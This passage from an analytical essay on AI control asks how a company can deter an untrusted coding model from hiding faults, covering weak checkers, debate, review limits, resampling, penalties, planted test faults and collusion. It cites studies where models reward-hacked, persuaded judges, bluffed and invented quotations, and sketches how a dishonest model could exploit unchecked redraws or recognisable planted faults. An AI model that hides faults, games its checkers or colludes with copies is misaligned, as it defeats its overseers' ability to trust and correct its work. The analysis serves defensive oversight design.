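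Weaker AI judges benefited much less. Without a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, so it would have been more accurate without the debate. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more favorable results for small judges. It found that a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer greatly reduced judges' accuracy, and that debate gave some protection, especially to the weaker of its two judges.

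One remedy is to add judges, which worked for people. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after. For AI judges, going from three to seven made no significant difference. Copies of one model tended to give in to the majority during discussion, whether or not it was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a large group of correlated judges repeats the same mistake at greater expense.

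One debater in each of these debates had to defend a falsehood, which makes the test partly adversarial. But that debater argued openly, against an opponent who could respond. The company's model would be hiding a fault in a file that looks finished, and nobody would have told the checker which claim to doubt.

### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to code review. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the answering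 model's defence. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

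Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. So h went up and a stayed about the same, which is what the software company in the earlier example needs. The judge could also be much worse than the worker at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5%. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the company wouldn't have to pay for a long debate.

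The worker in this experiment was trying to solve the problem, not to cheat, and the critic was free to agree with it. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. A company that used the worker's own model as the critic would have to trust a model that may be misaligned.

### When the worker learns what the checker misses

A checker's hit rate may fall if the worker learns from its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge model as the reward. The worker soon learned to persuade the judge, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. By the time training was 30% complete, one persuasive trick appeared in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

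The researchers then trained a critic alongside the worker and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that the worker was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. At its best, the worker got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy also didn't collapse afterwards, which matters more because a company with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

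But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the worker reply to the critic compensated for some of the judge's weakness.

Kenton and colleagues also told the worker to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This suggests that even a weak judge can make honest work the best strategy in training, at least on problems with clear answers. The result is much weaker evidence about a model with a lasting aim, which might solve every problem correctly in training and act dishonestly later. The researchers call their test relatively mild.

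### How much can people review?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to study human review at a company where AI writes most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output with AI. Compared with early 2025, the number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

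| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

If only reviews with a comment count as real checks, and such a review exposes 90% of hidden faults, then p from human review fell from 0.35 to 0.19, and the largest gain it could deter fell from 0.54L to 0.23L. This is pessimistic because a reviewer may study a change carefully without commenting, and the automated reviewers would also catch some faults.

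He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The company didn't revert a larger share of its code changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes. This is good evidence about honest mistakes that come to light quickly, but it isn't evidence about deliberately hidden faults, because a fault that nobody had found wouldn't affect either measure. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its engineers could spend on it, so reviewers elsewhere may be under less pressure.

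Automated checks cost less than human review, but they aren't free. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. The pair catches fewer dishonest actions than the thorough check would alone, because the thorough check never runs on what the light one misses. If each catches 90% of the dishonest actions it examines, the pair catches 81%.

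Srikumar and Nguyen also report that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter. Some of the 50 reviews in the example may therefore be careless. If a tired engineer recognises only half of the dishonest actions she reviews, p falls from 0.37 to 0.19. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor high-stakes work most heavily. The deterrence condition supports this, since a larger g requires a higher p, but the company has to guess correctly which tasks offer the model the most to gain.

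People also have to measure how good the checker is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when it is cheaper to measure a system's accuracy with an automated judge, corrected against a sample of human verdicts, than with random human audits. Even a judge that costs nothing to run saves money only if the corrected estimate is less uncertain than a random audit with the same number of human verdicts. When dishonesty is rare, the main difficulty is collecting a large enough sample. If one action in 1,000 is dishonest, the engineers would have to review about 10,000 random actions to find ten dishonest ones on which to measure h. At 50 reviews a week, that would take almost four years. Reviewing only the flagged actions wouldn't work, because it would leave out the dishonest actions that the checker missed.

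*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript to settle a yes-or-no question correctly, even when the question is complex. That is a mathematical result about ideal debaters. Carro and colleagues' human judges could read the whole debate and were still wrong 42% of the time.

### As the gap in ability grows

Engels and colleagues use Elo ratings, in which the checker's odds of winning a particular game fall tenfold for every 400 points by which the worker leads at that game. If winning means catching the cheating, those odds are p/(1 − p), and the checks deter gains of up to L times those odds. An evenly matched checker therefore deters gains up to L, one that is 400 points behind deters gains up to a tenth of L, and one that is 800 points behind deters gains up to a hundredth of L.

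These ratings are for the oversight game itself, so they depend on how much general ability helps each side. General ability helped overseers more than attackers in the debate, Mafia and escape games, but it helped attackers more in the game with hidden faults in code, which is the closest to the software company's problem.

The company could respond with more human review. In the example, 50 reviews and a hit rate of 80% gave a p of 0.37. If a stronger worker lowered the hit rate to 50%, the engineers would need 78 reviews to keep the same p, and at 37% they would have to review every flag. Below that, they would also have to review work that the checker had passed. At a hit rate of 20%, this would add more than 2,000 reviews a week. Even then, the engineers would have to recognise the faults, which also gets harder as the worker improves.

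A company could give the model narrower tasks, with clear rules for what counts as correct. Its engineers might ask for small functions with specified outputs instead of a whole payroll system, and require designs simple enough for the weaker, trusted model to follow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking only the claims that would change the decision if they were false, for example by running the test that a code review cites. But a company pays for a stronger model partly because it can produce designs that a weaker one wouldn't think of, and the weaker model can't check some of those designs.

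If the company does neither, it has to accept weaker deterrence and keep the model to work in which cheating would gain it little.

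## What changes if suspicious work is corrected or redone?

Overseers can also make cheating less rewarding by having suspicious work corrected or redone. When the checker flags a file, the software company can have its trusted model rewrite the file (editing) or have the coding model write it again (resampling). Neither needs an engineer, so the company can edit or resample all 108 flagged files in the earlier example, even though its engineers have time to review only 50.

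Suppose the coding model hides a fault in a file, and the checker flags it and the trusted model removes it with probability d. The coding model then gets nothing from the fault, but it doesn't lose anything either. If the fault survives, the model gains g. On average, cheating therefore leaves it better off than honest work by

(1 − d)g.

With a g of 10 and a d of 0.9, correction cuts the model's average gain from 10 to 1, which is still more than it would get by being honest. Even if d were 1, the model would do as well by making an attempt as by being honest. As long as a failed attempt carries no penalty, correction can't make honesty the better choice for the model.

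The model can also keep trying. If it plants a fault in each of ten files, and each fault has an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. If the company stopped using the model the first time it caught a fault, that chance would be 10%.

For honest work to be the best choice, a flag has to cost the model something. If that cost is k, honest work is at least as good as cheating when

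dk ≥ (1 − d)g.

With the same numbers, k must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This is the earlier deterrence condition with d in place of p and k in place of L. Correction alone is like catching cheats with L set to zero.

The company also has to score the model's own draft rather than the finished file. Otherwise, a model that slacked off gets credit for the trusted model's repairs.

### Giving back the profits

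American securities regulators have had the same problem with insider trading, the use of confidential information to trade shares. In 1981 two executives allegedly learned that a Kuwaiti company was about to buy their employer at a high price. One bought options for $1,940 and made about $40,000, and the other's father-in-law made almost $77,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to settle if the profits were returned and the executives promised to obey the law in future.

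In *SEC v. Randolph*, Orrick (1983) refused to sign the settlement, which he compared to telling someone caught stealing cookies to put them back in the jar. He thought the SEC should at least have asked for interest, which came to about $8,000. Interest mostly takes back what the money could have earned in the meantime. A company that repairs a file a month after release doesn't take back even that, because the model keeps whatever it gained from the fault during the month.

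An appeals court reversed Orrick's decision in 1984, but the SEC shared his view of the incentives and had already asked Congress for penalties of up to three times the profit. Penalties need to be larger when offenders escape more often. Merschat (2025), in *(Dis)Incentivizing Securities Fraud*, cites an estimate that only a third of corporate fraud is detected, and concludes that those caught should return their gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount. This matches the condition above, which requires k to be at least 2g when d is one third. In the 2023 cases that Merschat collected, the median penalty was only 30% of the profits returned, which would be enough only if d were at least 0.77.

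In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can recover illegal profits without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The ruling should let courts take back profits in more cases, but it doesn't add a penalty.

The company may need to penalise faults that the trusted model removes, even if this seems harsh when they did no harm. These faults are failed attempts, and Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that courts have to punish harmless attempts too if the expected punishment is to exceed the benefit of the crime. He adds that this raises the chance of punishment more cheaply than prosecuting more of the people who did harm. If the company penalised only faults that reached its customers, the model that made them would escape penalties for nine faults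 in ten, because those would be corrected first.

Raising d by a given percentage reduces the model's expected gain from cheating more than raising the penalty k by the same percentage. With g at 10, d at 0.9 and k at 1, cheating still gains the model 0.1 on average. Raising k by 1% lowers that by 0.009, but raising d by 1% lowers it by 0.099, eleven times as much, because the model is penalized more often and also keeps its gain less often. This complicates Becker's inference that offenders like risk. The legal scholars Mungan and Klick point out that such inferences depend on whether offenders forfeit their gains, because an offender who does can respond more to certainty than to severity without liking risk.

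### Correcting more than the company penalises

The company can correct everything the checker flags but penalise the model only when an engineer confirms that the work was dishonest. Penalising the model for every flag would mostly punish honest work.

In the earlier example with 50 reviews a week, the company let unreviewed work through, and the penalty deterred cheating for gains of up to 0.59 times its size. Suppose the trusted model now rewrites all the flagged work, always successfully. The chance of a penalty is still 0.37, but cheating now succeeds only in the 20% of cases that the checker misses. The same penalty then deters cheating for gains of up to 0.37/0.2, or about 1.85 times its size, which is roughly triple the earlier limit with the same number of reviews.

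### Drawing again

Asking the coding model to try again is often more attractive than asking a weaker model to repair its work, because the second attempt may be as good as the first. But trying again also gives a dishonest model a second chance to cheat.

Suppose the model cheats on 10% of its draws, the checker flags 90% of the dishonest ones and never flags honest work, and nobody checks the second draw. Out of 1,000 files, 100 are dishonest at first. The checker misses 10 of those. The model redoes the other 90 and cheats on 9, so 19 of the 1,000 files, or 1.9%, end up dishonest. In general, if the model cheats on a share c of its draws, the final share is

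c(1 − d) + dc².

| Share of draws that are dishonest | Dishonest work left after correction | Dishonest work left after one redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

Having the model redo suspicious work is almost as effective as correcting it if the model rarely cheats, but does nothing if the model always cheats. The model's average gain is g multiplied by the share of all work that is still dishonest afterwards, so without a penalty, a model that maximizes this gain will cheat every time.

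Checking the later draws helps unless the company repeats the request until a draw passes. A model that always cheats would then get a fault through every time, after ten draws on average. If the company instead allowed two draws and gave the task to the trusted model if the checker flagged both, a model that always cheats would get a fault through 19% of the time, compared with 10% if the trusted model took over after the first flag.

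### Are repeated attempts independent?

The 1.9% figure assumes that a model that cheated on the first draw is no more likely than usual to cheat on the second. Suppose instead that it cheats on every draw for one task in ten, perhaps whenever the file handles payments, and never on the others. It still cheats on 10% of draws overall, but redrawing a dishonest file always produces another dishonest file, so the final share of dishonest files stays at 10%. If a redraw of a dishonest file is dishonest only half the time, the final share is 5.5%.

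Software engineers made a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote overrides the mistakes of any one version. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs.

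The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

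Knight and Leveson had studied one fairly small program and concluded only that the method could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI coding agents on the same task forty years later. The agents, built on 23 models, worked from the original specification, and 48 of their programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for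 a single program to 131 for groups of three.

Each of those programs came from a different combination of agent, model and programming language, whereas a redraw comes from the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing redraws in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, where they had 12 models write repeated solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. For programs from the same model, it achieved only 27% with three programs and 24% with five.

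Changing the prompt to ask a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests its programs failed. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed. This matters for redrawing because a hidden fault may well cause harm only on unusual inputs.

All of these were honest mistakes, so they don't show how often a model that cheats once will cheat again. A calculating model seems more likely to repeat itself, since a fault worth planting in the first draft is usually worth planting in the second. It might behave differently if it knew it was redoing a task, for instance because the request included the reviewer's comments. If it also knew that nobody would check the second draft, it would have a strong reason to wait and cheat on that one. The company should therefore make the second request look like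 the first, and check at least some of the results.

### What honest work loses

Correction also makes some honest work worse. In the earlier example, the trusted model would rewrite about 100 honest actions a week along with 8 dishonest ones. If the coding model's honest work succeeds 90% of the time and the trusted model's rewrites succeed 60% of the time, correction stops the 8 dishonest actions but causes about 30 extra failures a week. The loss is smaller if the trusted model can change only the suspicious lines. It could also be larger, because a weak checker may flag designs it can't evaluate, which are likely to include some of the best.

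Direct evidence on the size of this loss is scarce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a related result: a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. The models often chose the same wrong answer, so the majority sometimes overruled a better model that was right. Voting differs from correction, but both can replace a strong model's answer with one that weaker models prefer.

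A needless redraw uses extra computing time, but it lowers average quality only if the checker flags good work more often than ordinary work. Suppose one honest draft in five contains a clever design worth 2, and the rest are ordinary and worth 1, for an average of 1.2. If the checker flags every clever draft and the company accepts the second attempt, one file in 25 ends up with a clever design, and the average falls to 1.04. If the company keeps redrawing until a draft passes, it gets no clever designs.

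Neither method does much about deliberate slacking. The trusted model usually can't write the better program that the coding model could have written, and the coding model can slack again on the second draft.

The company can catch more faults if it accepts more of this damage. Each week, the more sensitive setting from the earlier example lets through 1.5 fewer dishonest actions, but the trusted model rewrites about 400 more pieces of honest work. If the number of attempts stays the same, the change is worthwhile only if a dishonest action does more than about 270 times as much damage as a needless rewrite. It may well do that much damage in code that handles customers' passwords, but probably not in code that draws the company's logo.

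## Who checks a checker that is not trusted?

If the trusted model can't understand the coding model's designs, the software company may have to use another untrusted model to check them. The company then has two models to keep honest, and its engineers can't understand the work of either.

Assume for now that the worker and checker don't collude. The checker then responds only to what the company gives it, not to whether the worker's hidden faults survive. Reading a file carefully uses resources, such as computing time, that the checker could use for other things. It may therefore skip the reading and report that it found no fault.

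### Paying for a report that nobody can verify

The economist David Rahman proposed a contract for this situation in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), the working version of an article he published in 2012. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant but is too busy to check the till, so she hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that all is well, he will make that report every night without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count.

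Her solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Unless he counts the money, he doesn't know which report will earn him his wage.

The software company's engineers could do the same by secretly planting faults in some files, keeping clean copies, and sending the faulty versions to the checker among the rest. Let s be the share of files with a planted fault and c the cost of reading a file. The company pays A when the checker flags a planted fault and B when it passes a file in which the engineers planted nothing. A checker that reads everything and makes no mistakes gets sA + (1 − s)B − c per file on average. If it passes everything unread it gets (1 − s)B, and if it flags everything unread it gets sA. Honest checking is at least as good as either shortcut when

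sA ≥ c and (1 − s)B ≥ c.

If reading a file costs the checker 1 and 2% of files contain planted faults, A must be at least 1/0.02, or 50, and B at least 1/0.98, or about 1.02. At exactly these amounts, the checker does equally well by reading or guessing, so the company should pay slightly more.

| Share of files with a planted fault | Lowest payment for flagging one | Lowest payment for passing any other file |
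|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.001 |

In every row, the company spends an average of 2 per file, twice the cost of reading. It can plant faults less often only if it can afford a larger payment for each flag. If the most it can offer for a single flag is 20, it has to plant faults in at least 5% of files. It can't stop planting them altogether, because a checker that expected only honest work would have no reason to read, and the worker could then cheat.

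Real checkers make mistakes. If the checker flags a share h of the planted faults and a share a of the other files, both payments have to rise by a factor of 1/(h − a). With the earlier hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1%, the payments are about 63 and 1.29. As h gets closer to a, the checker learns less from reading, and the payments needed to make reading worth the effort grow without limit.

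The company gains from this because the checker can't distinguish genuine faults from planted ones, so it flags both. Even if genuine faults were as common as planted ones, flagging a faulty file would give the checker an even chance of a payoff of 50, while passing it would give an even chance of a payoff of 1.02. The coding model then faces a checker with an incentive to flag its faults, and the deterrence condition applies as before.

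Planted faults also make it much easier to measure the checker. If the engineers plant faults in 2% of 10,000 weekly actions, they get 200 test cases in a week, instead of ten in almost four years of random reviews. With 200 cases, they can estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about 6 percentage points.

Many organisations already plant similar tests. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the American border to test the patrols, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small online jobs, mixes in images whose quality is already known. These examples show that planting tests is practical, but not how well it works against someone who studies them.

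### What a planted fault has to look like

The scheme fails if the checker can tell planted faults from genuine ones. It could then read each file just far enough to recognise a planted fault, collect its 50, and pass everything else. Its record would be perfect even though it missed every genuine fault. The scheme also fails if planted faults are easier to find, because a quick skim would then earn nearly the full reward. A checker that finds 95% of the planted faults might be finding only 10% of the genuine ones.

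Planted faults are hardest to make realistic when the company most needs a strong checker. If the engineers could hide a fault as well as the coding model can, they could probably also find such faults without the checker. They can reuse real faults from the past, but only those that somebody caught.

Rahman's main model suggests another source. In it, a monitor called Robinson reports on a worker called Friday. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk, and pays Robinson for a report that matches the instruction. Similarly, the company could secretly order the coding model to hide a fault in a file. The fault could be as subtle as the model can make it.

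Even without the checker's help, a misaligned worker could do a poor job of hiding the faults it was ordered to plant, or always choose a kind that it would never use for its own purposes, so that the checker learns to look for the wrong thing. The company could pay the worker more when the checker misses an ordered fault. The worker would then have a reason to use its best methods, though it might still save one for a more important occasion.

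A checker may also neglect its job in ways that no planted fault would reveal. Rahman proves that some of these are harmless. If a checker that reads only every other line would report as accurately as one that reads every line, whatever the worker did, it is still doing its job. The owner in Rahman's model therefore has to discourage only the neglect that some planted fault would expose.

The proof assumes that the owner can arrange every kind of misconduct that matters. A company can't plant an attack that none of its staff has thought of, and it may not know how to tell the worker to attempt one. A checker that missed only attacks of that kind would pass every test.

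The contract also assumes that the owner keeps her word. A company that owed the checker 50 could save money by denying that it had planted the fault. To prevent this, it could publish a hash of the list of planted files in advance and reveal the list afterwards, so that anyone could confirm the list hadn't changed.

Training scores could serve as the reward for a reward-maximising checker, but a score of 50 on one file in fifty might work no better than the rare, enormous fines in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Although rewards may differ from fines in this respect, it seems safer to plant faults often during training and keep the scores moderate.

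### Forced errors in a computing market

Computer scientists reached much the same solution in a different way. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system in which people pay strangers to run computations for Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by a large network of computers. One stranger, the solver, runs the computation, and others, the verifiers, may check the answer.

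Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit pays verifiers for finding errors and makes sure that there are some to find. They also considered paying for each check, but that wouldn't give verifiers a reason to check properly. Paying for errors does, but verifiers have little reason to look if they don't expect to find any. So in about one task in a thousand, the rules force the solver to submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who reports it wins a jackpot. The jackpot has to be worth about a thousand times fair pay for checking that task, as in the last row of the table above.

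TrueBit is meant to solve the verifier's dilemma. Computers on cryptocurrency networks are supposed to check one another's transactions, but checking takes time and usually finds nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner see the Bitcoin network's temporary split in July 2015 as a result of this. *Looking for Attention* (2025), which designs random attention tests for checkers in a related kind of system, notes that the dilemma persists even with strong penalties for fraud. If the penalties work, fraud becomes rarer, and the checkers have even less to find.

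TrueBit deters false alarms differently from Rahman's contract, by making a verifier put down a deposit that it loses if its challenge turns out to be wrong. For the software company, fining the checker 1.02 for each false alarm would deter blind flagging just as well as paying it 1.02 for each file it passes. The fine would also halve the average pay to 1 per file, which just covers the cost of reading, but it works only if the checker has something to lose.

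It also matters when the solver and the verifiers learn that an error is forced. The solver first prepares a right answer and a wrong one and publishes a hash of each. A random draw then determines which one it must present. The draw depends partly on the next block of entries in the ledger, which the solver can't predict, so it can't volunteer only for tasks with forced errors. The draw also depends on a secret number that only the solver knows, so the verifiers don't learn whether an error was forced until they have decided whether to challenge the answer. The customer still gets a correct answer, because the solver had to prepare one.

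A hash also makes a wrong answer look like a correct one, so a verifier has to do the computation to tell them apart. The software company doesn't have this advantage because its checker sees the whole file, including any odd phrasing or unusual edit that gives away a planted fault.

TrueBit can also settle disputes with a judge much weaker than the parties. The solver and the challenger narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller stretches of the computation until they reach a single step, which the network checks. If each round cuts the stretch to a tenth, a computation of a million steps takes six rounds. Most disagreements about the design of a payroll system can't be narrowed like this. But the company could require the checker to back up a flag with an input that triggers the fault, and an engineer could run the system on that input.

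Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself to fund all this checking. Part of the tax goes on attracting enough strangers to every task, which a company running its own checker wouldn't have to do. They also call the appeal of forced errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because a large jackpot attracts people who want to win it without checking anything.

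### Two workers on one job

Instead of hiring a checker, the company could have several workers do the same job and compare their answers. Belenkiy and colleagues, whose boss could fine a single contractor after a random check, also let the boss give a job to m contractors and redo it only if their answers differ. If all the cheats give the same wrong answer, the boss catches them only when at least one contractor did the work. If each contractor is honest with probability h, the chance that all m − 1 of a cheat's colleagues are also cheating is (1 − h)^(m−1), so the boss catches the cheat with probability

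p = 1 − (1 − h)^(m−1).

With h at 0.1, p is 0.1 for two contractors, 0.34 for five and 0.61 for ten. Even a p of 0.1 can deter cheating if the fine is at least nine times the reward. By comparison, standard methods for tolerating bad participants typically need more than 60% of all participants to be honest. But the formula only holds if each contractor's honesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful for copies of one model.

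It also assumes that some contractors are honest whatever the incentives. Suppose instead that there are two contractors and both do whatever pays best. The reward is 2, the work costs 1 and the fine is 4. A shortcut costs nothing but always gives the same wrong answer. The table shows what a contractor earns.

| | The other does the work | The other takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 1 | 1 |
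| Takes the shortcut | −4 | 2 |

There are two equilibria in which each contractor's choice is certain. If both do the work, neither gains by switching to the shortcut, because the answers would differ and the boss would fine the cheat. If both take the shortcut, neither gains by switching to honest work, which would only add the cost of the work. Both contractors earn more in the cheating equilibrium, and the boss never finds out because the answers agree. They can end up there without communicating if each expects the other to cheat.

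In this example, a contractor does better by working if it thinks the chance that the other contractor will work too is more than 1 in 6. Raising the fine lowers that threshold but can't remove the equilibrium where both cheat, because the boss fines nobody when the answers agree.

A bounty can remove the equilibrium in which both contractors cheat. When the answers differ, the boss redoes the job and pays an extra b to a contractor whose answer was right. A contractor that works while the other cheats now earns 1 + b instead of 1. If b is more than 1, this is better than the 2 it would earn by cheating too. Working is then the better choice whatever the other contractor does, so only the honest equilibrium remains.

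More generally, let e be the cost that the shortcut saves and q the chance that its answer is right. The boss pays the bounty only when the shortcut's answer is wrong, so the bounty must satisfy

b ≥ e/(1 − q).

The boss may not know e, but no contractor would take the job if e were greater than the reward r, so a bounty of r/(1 − q), which is 2 in the example, is always enough. Once both contractors are honest, their answers agree and the boss never has to pay the bounty, whereas under Rahman's contract the company keeps paying for the faults it plants.

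Under Belenkiy and colleagues' own payoffs, a fine just above zero is enough only if the shortcut is rarely right, though they say any fine above zero is enough. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, an honest contractor in the example still earns 1, and one that takes the shortcut when the other does the work earns 1.8 minus a tenth of the fine. The fine then has to be at least 8, and the bounty at least 10.

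Comparing reports is a much less attractive way to check checkers when faults are rare, because a checker can report no fault without reading and usually be right. If 2% of the files have a fault, that report is right 98% of the time, and with a reading cost of 1 the bounty has to be at least 50, the same as Rahman's payment for a planted fault. If one file in 1,000 has a fault, the bounty has to be at least 1,000. Adding a second checker doesn't create more faults to find, so the company might as well plant faults and pay for one checker.

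Comparing answers works better for tasks where a lazy answer is nearly always wrong, such as long calculations. Even then, someone has to decide who is right when the answers differ. The boss in Belenkiy and colleagues' paper can redo the job, but the software company's engineers often can't.

### Guards for the guards

When engineers plant faults, they know where the faults are and can grade the checker's reports without following its reasoning, so the company doesn't need a second checker for the first. Where engineers can't plant faults, the company might have a second model check the first model's reports, then need a third to check the second, and so on.

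In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He thought the chain of guardians could still end, because some guardians are honest for ethical reasons and others gain from enforcing the rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials caught them in a sting operation that also advanced the officials' careers.

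Hurwicz also suggested a circle in which guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Levine and Modica (2016) show in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* that such a circle can work even if nobody is honest by nature, provided that there is no fixed last round. In a last round, auditors would skip their audits because nobody would check them afterwards. The auditors in the round before would then know that nobody would check them either, so they would skip theirs too.

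In their model, another round follows each round with some probability. Suppose an audit reduces the auditor's payoff by 1, a punishment reduces it by 10, and skipping an audit raises the chance of punishment in the next round by 50 percentage points. Auditing is then worthwhile for the auditor if the probability of a next round is at least 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 is 1. At that probability, the regress has no fixed last round, but once auditing has started it lasts only 1.25 rounds on average and so takes fairly few resources.

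In Levine and Modica's scheme, the members of a group choose for themselves which behaviour to enforce. The paper's examples of such groups include unions and criminal gangs. A circle of models could use the same scheme to enforce slacking.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that Hurwicz's circle would work, partly because each monitor has some indirect control over its own monitor. He instead studies a chain in which a new monitor investigates each accusation. The first monitor may accuse a suspect of a crime, the second may accuse the first of making that up, and so on until a monitor reports finding nothing. Each monitor can investigate honestly, accuse without investigating, or end the chain without investigating.

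Moderate rewards and fines can be enough if neighbours in the chain make no deals. Suppose an investigation costs 1 and exposes wrongdoing 80% of the time. Under Strulovici's payoff formulas, a reward of about 12.6 for an accusation and a fine of about 17.4 for the accused at every level allow an equilibrium in which monitors investigate honestly 90% of the time. About one accusation in ten is still baseless, so the next monitor has something to find.

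With the same numbers, two monitors could both gain from a deal that would ruin the chain. A monitor caught making a baseless accusation stands to lose 17.4, while the monitor that caught it would gain at most 12.6 by reporting it. Both do better if the first gives the second 15 to keep quiet.

To prevent this, the reward for exposing a monitor has to be at least as large as the fine that monitor would pay. But the fine for a baseless accusation must be larger than the reward for making one, because investigations sometimes fail. If the next monitor always investigates and succeeds 80% of the time, the fine has to be at least 25% larger than the reward. Each reward is then at least 25% larger than the one before, so the reward twenty levels up is at least about 87 times the first.

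Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards are capped, no monitor in a chain that rules out such deals will investigate honestly. At some level the necessary reward exceeds the cap, so the monitor there has no reason to be honest. The monitor before it then has no reason to fear an investigation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first. His proof assumes monitors without ethical motives, so a company could still rely on a chain that reaches a checker it has other reasons to trust.

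## When does collusion between copies defeat the checks?

A company that gives two workers the same job and compares their answers won't catch an error if the workers agree on the same wrong answer. In the same paper that set limits on fines, rewards and audits, Khouzani and colleagues work out what a second worker is worth when the two might do this.

Hiring a second worker can save the employer money if the two don't collude. Suppose honest work costs a worker 1, the largest possible fine is 4, and an audit costs the employer 1. With one worker, the employer has to audit one job in five and pays 1.2 per job. It could instead give one job in nine to both workers, without telling them which, and fine both if their answers differ. It then needs no audits and pays about 1.11 per job.

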